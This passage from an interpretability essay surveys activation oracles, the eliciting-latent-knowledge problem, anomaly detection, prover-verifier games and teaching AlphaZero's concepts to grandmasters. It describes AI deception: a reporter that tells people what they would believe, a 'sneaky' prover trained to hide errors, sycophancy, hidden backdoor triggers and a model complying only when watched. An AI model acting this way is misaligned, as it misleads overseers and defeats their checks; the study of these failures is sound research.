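Supporters of trained interpreters can cite a single recipe that worked on several Claude models and on open models, and that helped agents solve an audit that the SAE did not help them solve. They have less reason to credit reinforcement learning with the interpreters' human concepts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into activation oracles, a version trained only with the warm start sometimes did better than versions trained further. A simpler method, which trains a model to reproduce the text before an activation, was often competitive and took less compute.

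The garbled runs and the false summaries are good evidence for the weak exemption claim. In both cases reconstruction improved without producing descriptions that were readable or true, so those qualities had to come from something other than better reconstruction. The cases give almost no support to the strong claim, because people contributed a prompt, a penalty and some design choices to the autoencoder, and none of these required anyone to reverse-engineer the network. The best reply for a defender of the strong claim is that the adapters and the explainers learned from the output of interpretability tools that people had designed.

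The 4,097-number adapter gives some support to the view that networks already share our concepts. But every target in these experiments had learned from human writing, so the results cannot show whether networks would form these concepts from the structure of the world or learn them only because people wrote them down. A network such as AlphaZero, which was not trained on human writing, would be a better test. The autoencoder's method would need changes, because a copy of AlphaZero cannot write a description. Researchers would have to connect AlphaZero's activations to a separate language model, and the results for Qwen suggest that this is harder than interpreting a closely related model.

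The strongest result for people who would give up human comprehension is that the descriptions are incomplete. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the model may be unable to put some of the missing information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and may be unable to describe it, even though mechanistic methods can detect it. An algorithm that reads activations directly would not have that problem, and it could use a garbled code as easily as English.

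## Whether readable explanations stay true to the model

An interpreter can describe a model in clear English and still be wrong about it. Steinhardt proposed rewarding interpreters for how well a reader does with their help, which would use computation to improve comprehension directly. The effect of this training depends on how it measures comprehension. If readers answer questions with checkable answers, the training rewards understanding of whatever the questions cover. If they instead rate how clear or convincing an explanation is, it rewards their sense of understanding, and a false explanation may score as well as a true one.

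Ratings have already had this effect on ordinary answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. But the predictor could hardly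 predict what a tampered camera will show unless it represented the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts, which it represents but people cannot see.

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a kind of interpreter that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label only the scenes they understand, so the training uses scenes in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

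- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that information into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and reports that.

Suppose people label 1,000 scenes correctly. The direct translator, which reports the truth, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, both match every label. Another million correctly labelled scenes wouldn't distinguish them, because the truth and the person's belief are the same in each. If people mislabel ten of the 1,000, the direct translator is marked wrong on those ten while the human simulator keeps a perfect score. The two differ only where a person would be fooled, and there the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe when it isn't.

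Christiano and colleagues look for data that would distinguish a reporter that translates the model's knowledge from one that simulates a person's judgment. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague, and then label what actually happened. If the camera has 100 software flaws, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while the colleague checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the colleague would then get the scene wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws, would get it right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

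AI assistants could teach people more physics, but teaching them everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage, but if that model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, they could predict the footage and still not know what had happened to the diamond. This is the mismatch between human and model ontologies that the exemption claim starts from.

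Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An honest reporter gives the answer y that maximises

P(Y = y | what the reporter observes)

according to its own beliefs. An evaluation simulator, their general version of the human simulator, gives the y that maximises

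P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it, no training strategy that selects reporters only by capability can guarantee an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the reporter can learn, every fully capable reporter is dishonest.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. It also assumes that people and the reporter share the same variables, so any mismatch between their ontologies is a further difficulty. It does show that a strategy favouring the honest reporter has to use something besides the reporter's answers, such as how it computes them.

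### Remedies and their present standing

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that training could add to the score for correct answers. For each one they looked for a conceivable case in which the human simulator would still win:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A complicated reporter | Translation needs only a dictionary, while simulation needs a whole model of a person | The predictor is so complicated that the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
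| A slow reporter | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | A person's inferences are cheap to simulate |
| Relying on the last things the predictor computes | The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage | The thief disables the camera first, so it is clear early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage | The simulator checks for the expected predictor and answers nonsense with any other |
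| Inconsistent answers across scenes | A simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | The reporter learns to keep its false answers consistent |

These arguments concern the worst case, and a penalty that fails in one imaginable vault might work well in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought that penalizing slow reporters left some hope, especially when combined with the penalty on inconsistency. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues partly explain why it is hard but offer no solution.

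Experiments have mostly tested the simpler hope that a language model already has a concept of truth that light training can bring out. One method trains on easy questions with known answers and relies on the model to generalise to hard ones. Another uses no labels and looks for a direction in activation space along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Truth fits this pattern, but so do other properties. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

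They also tested whether the methods could spot malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious command gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the method trained on easy labelled questions did well, and only on a model with 70 billion parameters, where it scored 0.87. On a model with 8 billion, it scored 0.67.

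Unsupervised methods cannot elicit a concept that the model does not associate with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined good poems as those that mention the sun, then asked a model to pick the better of two poems without telling it this definition. An unsupervised method did no better than guessing, as the weak exemption claim would predict.

More pretraining doesn't reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that separates what is true from what sounds true. The test first gives the model examples in which true statements sound true and false ones sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following the truth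 and following what sounds true.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later proposed a remedy that needs no reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it forecasts that tampering will make the diamond appear to stay. A detector learns how the predictor behaves in ordinary scenes and flags cases where something inside it works differently, even if nobody can identify the difference.

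In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to answer correctly for people with names like Alice and to follow a faulty rule for people with names like Bob. The best detectors, which also had access to unlabelled test examples, averaged an AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task.

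A newer idea is to tell the model how good its feedback is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then have the trained model answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong sums, and a label stated how suggestible the evaluator was. With the strictest label, which the model had never seen in training, it wrongly accepted sums 22% of the time, compared with 48% without labels. However, three of nine runs stayed as sycophantic as before. In a second experiment, biased training lowered a model's score for political even-handedness from 82% to 50%, and the labels raised it to 65%.

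None of these remedies is reliable yet. Their failures would also be hard to notice, because people most need the methods where they have no correct answers to check them against. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed in use until something goes badly wrong.

### Whether interpreters read more than the text

Trained interpreters can take a shortcut much like the human simulator's. An activation usually contains a good deal of information about the nearby text, so an interpreter can reconstruct that text and answer as any reader of it would, without using anything else about the model's state. Researchers call this text inversion. Activation oracles are especially prone to it because much of their training is predicting the surrounding words.

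*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests could not rule out that explanations generated from a model's activations convey only what its input text reveals. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency. LatentQA, the method behind activation oracles, answered 64% of the questions correctly from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text also got 64%. With another model, Ministral, reading the text scored 68% and LatentQA scored 61%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. Answers based on these imperfect reconstructions matched LatentQA's on most of the tasks.

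The researchers next devised a test in which the text would not help. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, then asked an interpreter about a person's country or favourite food when the target had read only the person's name. When the names were typical of the country, LatentQA gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, the figure fell to 3%. The interpreter's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the target had learned only the shuffled ones, so the interpreter was evidently guessing from the names.

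In the reverse experiment, the interpreter, but not the target, had been trained on the invented biographies. The interpreter's answers still matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time. Chance probably explains some of those matches, since each fact had at most ten possible values.

These results come from fairly small models and from interpreters trained on narrow data. The more broadly trained oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did recover some facts of this kind, but most of their answers were wrong, and an investigator would not have known which ones were wrong.

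### Holding the text fixed

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on a model reasoning through ordinary problems. About half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were confabulations. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When asked for the number the model was about to produce, the oracle gave "10" or "12" for one sum after another, including sums whose answers were 138 and −8,369.

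Their most informative test kept the words the same and changed the model's state. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and another gave only its area. The researchers took a neutral phrase from the model's reasoning about the complete problem, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted it into the reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle received activations from identical words, but in the incomplete problem the model lacked information it needed. An oracle that could detect this from the activations should have answered differently for the two problems, but the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases.

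In another test, the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it would change its mind for a different reason, again leaving the tested passage unchanged. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a word from just before the tested passage.

The oracle did better when the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, reporting thoughts about the sea and adventure before another language model could detect any difference in the text. It also identified why the model was changing course in 66% of 15 multiple-choice questions, against 47% for a language model given only the same few words. Oracles may therefore be much better at detecting a steady shift in a model's activations than at following its reasoning. That would help explain their success on fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning can produce a similar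 shift.

### An attempt to build better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these faults through training. Their most effective change was to the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two, then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. They also trained on text the target had written, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the signal the oracle received.

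To measure the results, they built AObench, a collection of tests designed to resist text inversion. One test feeds activations from the same words in different contexts to the oracle, as Jakkli and colleagues had done, and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. On a scale where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone brought it to 0.310. Confabulation increased at first, because an oracle that makes specific claims has more ways to be wrong. With the later changes, the score for avoiding it rose from 69% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.08 to 0.21, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal and the gain in ease of use as substantial. How much the extra layers contributed is unclear, since the conference abstract for *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial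 benefit from them.

They also found that some earlier tests had underestimated oracles. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". Its AUC was still 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. The bias toward "No" may not explain all of the poor results, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported low AUCs. Oracles also did better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.3 out of 5 with activations from one token and 2.1 with activations from fifty, which was slightly better than a model that read the whole text.

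Repeating a question can filter out many confabulations. On the test with secret words, the oracle was right 47% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94% were right, but only about a fifth of the cases remained. This method cannot detect mistakes that the oracle makes every time, such as answering "10" to every sum.

The negative results bear directly on the bitter lesson. Oracles trained for a narrow task often matched a linear probe but never clearly beat one. Using a language model to reward good answers was unstable because it could not reliably distinguish them from bad ones. More computation in training steadily reduced the error on predicting surrounding text, but Bauer and colleagues warn that this improvement may reflect surface patterns and not carry over to the tests.

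In one early comparison, the researchers trained a model that received the text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better at monitoring a model than a system that reads its text.

### What human readers can check

The tests of oracles used language models as judges. Earlier tests with people suggest that people are poor judges of which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict what a classifier would do on new inputs, with and without explanations of its decisions. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped, each in one type of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

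*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) examined the explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Such expectations were often wrong, and plausible explanations did not make them more accurate. Rewarding an interpreter for explanations that people like could therefore leave those people no better at predicting the model.

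Training can instead reward work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model to write solutions to school maths problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could judge. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far. Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution and reject every wrong one.

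They then gave solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the training had used no human judgements. This is good evidence for part of Steinhardt's proposal, since a small model was a useful stand-in for human readers. However, people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The same process taught a model both to be clear and to hide mistakes from people, and only the known answers to the problems determined which solutions were rewarded for being convincing.

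The model trained to be checkable also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The first learns only to solve problems. The second, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the first model's answer. In their experiments with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model trained roughly as in Kirchner and colleagues' work got 22.3%. They did not test the translations on people. Another successor, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), proposes measuring the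 readability of a model's reasoning by whether a weaker model can take over partway through and finish it.

A solution that is easy to check can still be unfaithful to the model. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish faithfulness from legibility, which lets a reader verify the answer however the model reached it. The translator adds to the problem because it may justify the answer with reasoning the solver never used. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. But an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a server needs the reasoning the model actually used.

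### Testing explanations without trusting readers

Supporters of trained interpreters can answer that an explanation can be tested instead of judged by a reader's impression, because an explanation that is true of a model should help someone predict what the model will do. A researcher can give the explanation to a person or another model, collect predictions about new inputs, and run the target model to see which are right. The researcher also needs predictions from readers who see the same inputs without the explanation. If they correctly predict 70% of the target's answers and readers with the explanation predict 72%, the explanation has added two percentage points.

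Intervening on whatever the explanation names tests it further, because it can distinguish two explanations that fit everything the model has done so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description this way by altering the model's planned rhyme. The swimming pool test changes the model's state while keeping the words fixed.

This reply is largely right. Such tests revealed the oracles' failures even when their answers sounded sensible, and a computer can run many of these tests without a human judge. The tests can also serve as training signals, as they already do for explainers trained on measured interventions. An interpreter that scores well on predictions that can't be made from the text alone must have learned something about the model.

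But behavioural tests can't always distinguish between two explanations of a model. For example, a model that always follows its instructions and one that follows them only when someone could be watching will behave the same way in every test they recognise as a test. Researchers can sometimes tell which explanation is right by intervening on the model, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they first have to find the direction that represents the model's awareness of being tested.

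Tests are also little help in checking claims whose truth nobody can observe. If a reporter's answer is that the diamond is still in the vault, running the predictor again produces the same footage and the same answer. A researcher would need another way to look inside the vault, and there may not be one.

Even a successful intervention can leave the meaning of an explanation unclear. If suppressing a direction labelled "legal liability" makes a model refuse fewer requests, the direction affects refusals, but it might represent liability, harm in general, or a formal style that usually accompanies refusals. Testing varied inputs can rule out some of these labels, but Méloux and colleagues showed with an XOR network that two different algorithms can pass the same interventions perfectly. A description can also omit the most important motive and still pass every test of what it mentions.

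Tests on models with planted secrets reduce the uncertainty. But relying on the same interpreter to find a secret that nobody planted assumes that it will also work in cases people cannot check. The developers of the vault had to make the same assumption about their reporter.

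## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

People could check more of what an interpreter tells them if they learned some of the concepts they lack. People learn new concepts throughout their lives, so explaining a network could partly mean teaching. The exemption claim usually rests on the assumption that human concepts are fixed, so that anything unfamiliar in a network must be put into familiar words or left unexplained. But the third premise of the argument for exemption allows explanations in concepts that people can learn. The fourth premise must then hold for those concepts too, which requires that computation be unable to identify what people could learn. Chess offers the most direct test of whether computation can do this.

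AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned from self-play rather than human writing. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations, which is encouraging for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reported less encouraging results from a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The drop suggests the deeper layers rely on something less familiar, though it doesn't show whether a person could learn it.

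### Finding teachable concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction v in the activation space of one layer.

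AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for a direction that uses as few neurons as possible:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every move t

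Here zₜ⁺ is the activation t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequality, so the search has to exclude it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1) and (4, 2) along the preferred line and (1, 1) and (2, 3) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) scores 3 against 1, then 4 against 2, so it satisfies the inequality. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second move, scoring 2 against 3. Adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves rules out more directions and makes it less likely that v mixes several concepts. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

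Nobody had to name a concept in advance, but the researchers did choose where to look. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that mattered there. They also chose two layers whose activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). They interpreted the difference as a sign of knowledge that people lack. It is a fairly weak sign, since a network trained on its own games might distinguish more in those games regardless of what people know.

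The method produced too many candidate concepts, so Schut and colleagues filtered them by whether another AI could learn them. For each candidate they collected prototypes, which are positions where the candidate's direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained the student to copy the finished version's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. A student taught with prototypes improved much more than one taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

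The remaining concepts also had to be new. The researchers found the main directions of AlphaZero's activations on human games, h₁, h₂ and so on, and on its own games, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then asked which set rebuilds the concept better:

novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

Each minimum is the error left after choosing the best weights, β or γ. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions k that they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters. But the novelty score is based on a comparison of games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in play.

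### Four grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title of some kind. Each received three or four concepts that the other players did not. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

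| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), that player rises from 38% to 44%, and 44% fits 7 of 16.

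In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

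Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too low. If each concept counts as one observation, the reported rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

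What the grandmasters learned is less clear because, unlike the AI students, they had no comparison group that studied random positions. They may have learned a general lesson, that AlphaZero tends to play slow, strange-looking moves, and applied it to the second set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for professional players, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the matter, although there are few players at that level to recruit.

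The players also learned from examples rather than explanations. They called ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one clearly explained the purpose of a queen move. But the researchers concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles about one concept have in common. They tried to describe the concept, roughly as using tactical threats to serve long-term aims and improve piece placement, but that would fit a great deal of good chess. They also mapped how it relates to labelled concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrow it down only a little.

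A person can master a concept without being able to define it, as most speakers of a language do with its grammar. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, accepted use as the test of mastery. In 1988 he called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine communicates what it has learned to people in a form they can apply. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adopts this standard for AI systems that do research, and proposes checking whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The grandmasters passed a small version of that test. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness, because a player can find the right move for a reason unrelated to AlphaZero's.

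Go provides a larger but less conclusive example. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2023 study found that human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The improvement could have come from understanding AlphaGo's ideas or from copying its moves.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn concepts without names because they are good at learning from positions, but most explanations need words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. If a network has something close to the human idea of sentiment, people who call it "sentiment" may assume that the two are the same. A new label reminds them that they still have to find out how the two differ. People can also combine a new word with other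 words, as they combine "house" with "boat" to make "houseboat". A paragraph of description is too clumsy to combine this way.

They also consider the argument, based on the bitter lesson, that larger models will come to share human concepts without further effort. They reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman machines will widen it because they will contain knowledge that people don't have. This is a reasonable objection to waiting for scale to solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out using computation on the problem, as their own method does.

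The method adds one word w to a language model's vocabulary and leaves every existing weight unchanged. The only thing to train is the word's embedding e, the list of numbers the model looks up when it reads the word. The training examples are prompts x that contain the new word, each with a chosen answer y⁺ that shows the concept and a rejected answer y⁻ that doesn't. Training then finds

the e that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

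where the loss L falls as the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability relative to the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever makes the chosen answers likelier. A prompt without the word gets exactly the response it would have got before.

Two of the three experiments, all on Google's Gemma models, used newly trained words to teach the model human concepts. The unmodified model never complied on the test prompts when asked for a response of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. It complied much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the prompt. The second word stood for variety. When the unmodified model had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find the right number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing finds it within ten guesses 69% of the time, and adding the new word brought the model much closer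 to that rate.

The third experiment ran in the direction that matters for interpretability, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stands for what Gemma itself considers good. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was extremely "not good", which fits its habit of giving refusals low scores. On average, it scored the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" answers 3.2. A person can learn something about Gemma's taste from this, but the researchers measured only how the word affected the model, not what anyone learned from it.

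### Asking a model what its new words mean

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), found that a model can often describe a new word, although its training included no descriptions. The researchers trained Gemma on words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a second model condensed its replies into a description.

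To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect. If Gemma normally writes 40 sentences and the training examples average 1, a description that brings Gemma down to 10 closes 30/39 of the gap, or 77%. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the descriptions closed 83%. A word that made Gemma overuse "like" closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%, so some concepts were much harder to put into words.

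The test can also overrate a description. The description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, meaning it produced wrong answers more reliably than the training examples did. But its instructions were to reply with random words or strings, misspellings and refusals. The word was trained on answers that were simply incorrect, so a reader would get an odd picture of it from this description.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues thought "lack" was unrelated, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers use the term "machine-only synonyms" for English words that affect machines in ways no human reader would expect. A score based on a model's behaviour rewards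 "lack" just as a reconstruction score can reward a private code, which again supports the weak exemption claim.

One concept in the study, less human than the others, covered answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the trained word and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. A person can use the word to ask for these answers without knowing what they have in common, which helps with controlling the model but is not enough for understanding the concept.

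### Models that teach their users

A good teacher could supply that step by finding out what the learner already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model should take this role. Over a long conversation, it would track what its user knows and finds confusing, and choose explanations to suit. The proposal extends the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on. A chess tutor based on AlphaZero might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce and name a new concept, set puzzles for it, and answer the player's questions, whereas the grandmasters in the study could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves.

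The tutor is hypothetical, but Kim and colleagues would test one by prediction, as researchers can test a written explanation. After a lesson on a model's concept of a good answer, for example, the learner should predict the model's ratings of new answers more accurately. Prediction tests extend beyond games with a clear score, at least to concepts that the model can be made to apply on demand. Where nobody can query the concept directly, Kim and colleagues would measure the learner's results instead, such as a chess player's rating.

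Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model, since a model that teaches people can also mislead them. For detecting deception, they recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, because a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it doesn't control. Even an honest model may be an unreliable source about itself, because models often can't explain why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. Such a model could teach a clear and memorable account of a concept it doesn't use.

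### The time it takes to learn

The AlphaZero study counts against the fourth premise of the exemption argument. Computation helped to pick out concepts that people could learn, with an AI student in place of a human reader, much as Steinhardt proposes. The filters removed more than 98% of the candidates before a grandmaster saw any puzzles. People designed these filters, but they didn't examine AlphaZero's neurons or guess what its concepts might be. More computation would let researchers search more positions, try more AI students and rank more candidates, which is the kind of progress Sutton predicts.

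However, an AI student is only a rough guide to a human one. All 13 concepts had passed the AI student's test, but the grandmasters did no better on five of them. With only four puzzles per concept, some of those failures may be due to chance, while others may involve concepts that are easier for a network to learn than for a person. Finding out which would require testing more people for longer.

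The time people need to learn a machine's concepts is the best remaining ground for an exemption, though a limited one. According to the preprint, the researchers asked each player to study for an hour, with two hours of testing before and two after. An hour for three or four concepts is 15 to 20 minutes each, so 1,000 concepts would take one person roughly 250 to 330 hours of study, and the players still missed about half of the new puzzles. Faster chips would produce the list of concepts sooner but wouldn't reduce the study time. Better teaching might reduce it, and different people could learn different concepts. But an explanation that draws on 40 new concepts is little use if ten specialists know four each and nobody can follow the whole.

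The same limit slows the training of the teacher. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times without people, but a teacher rewarded for what people learn needs a person for every lesson. People also differ in background and can't unlearn a concept to try a second lesson on it. Kim and colleagues call these learners "entangled" in the method and expect progress to be difficult to automate without them. They suggest using language models as stand-ins during development and real learners for the final evaluation. Human lessons would then be a small share of the total, although the stand-ins could drift towards explanations like "lack" if nobody checked them often enough.

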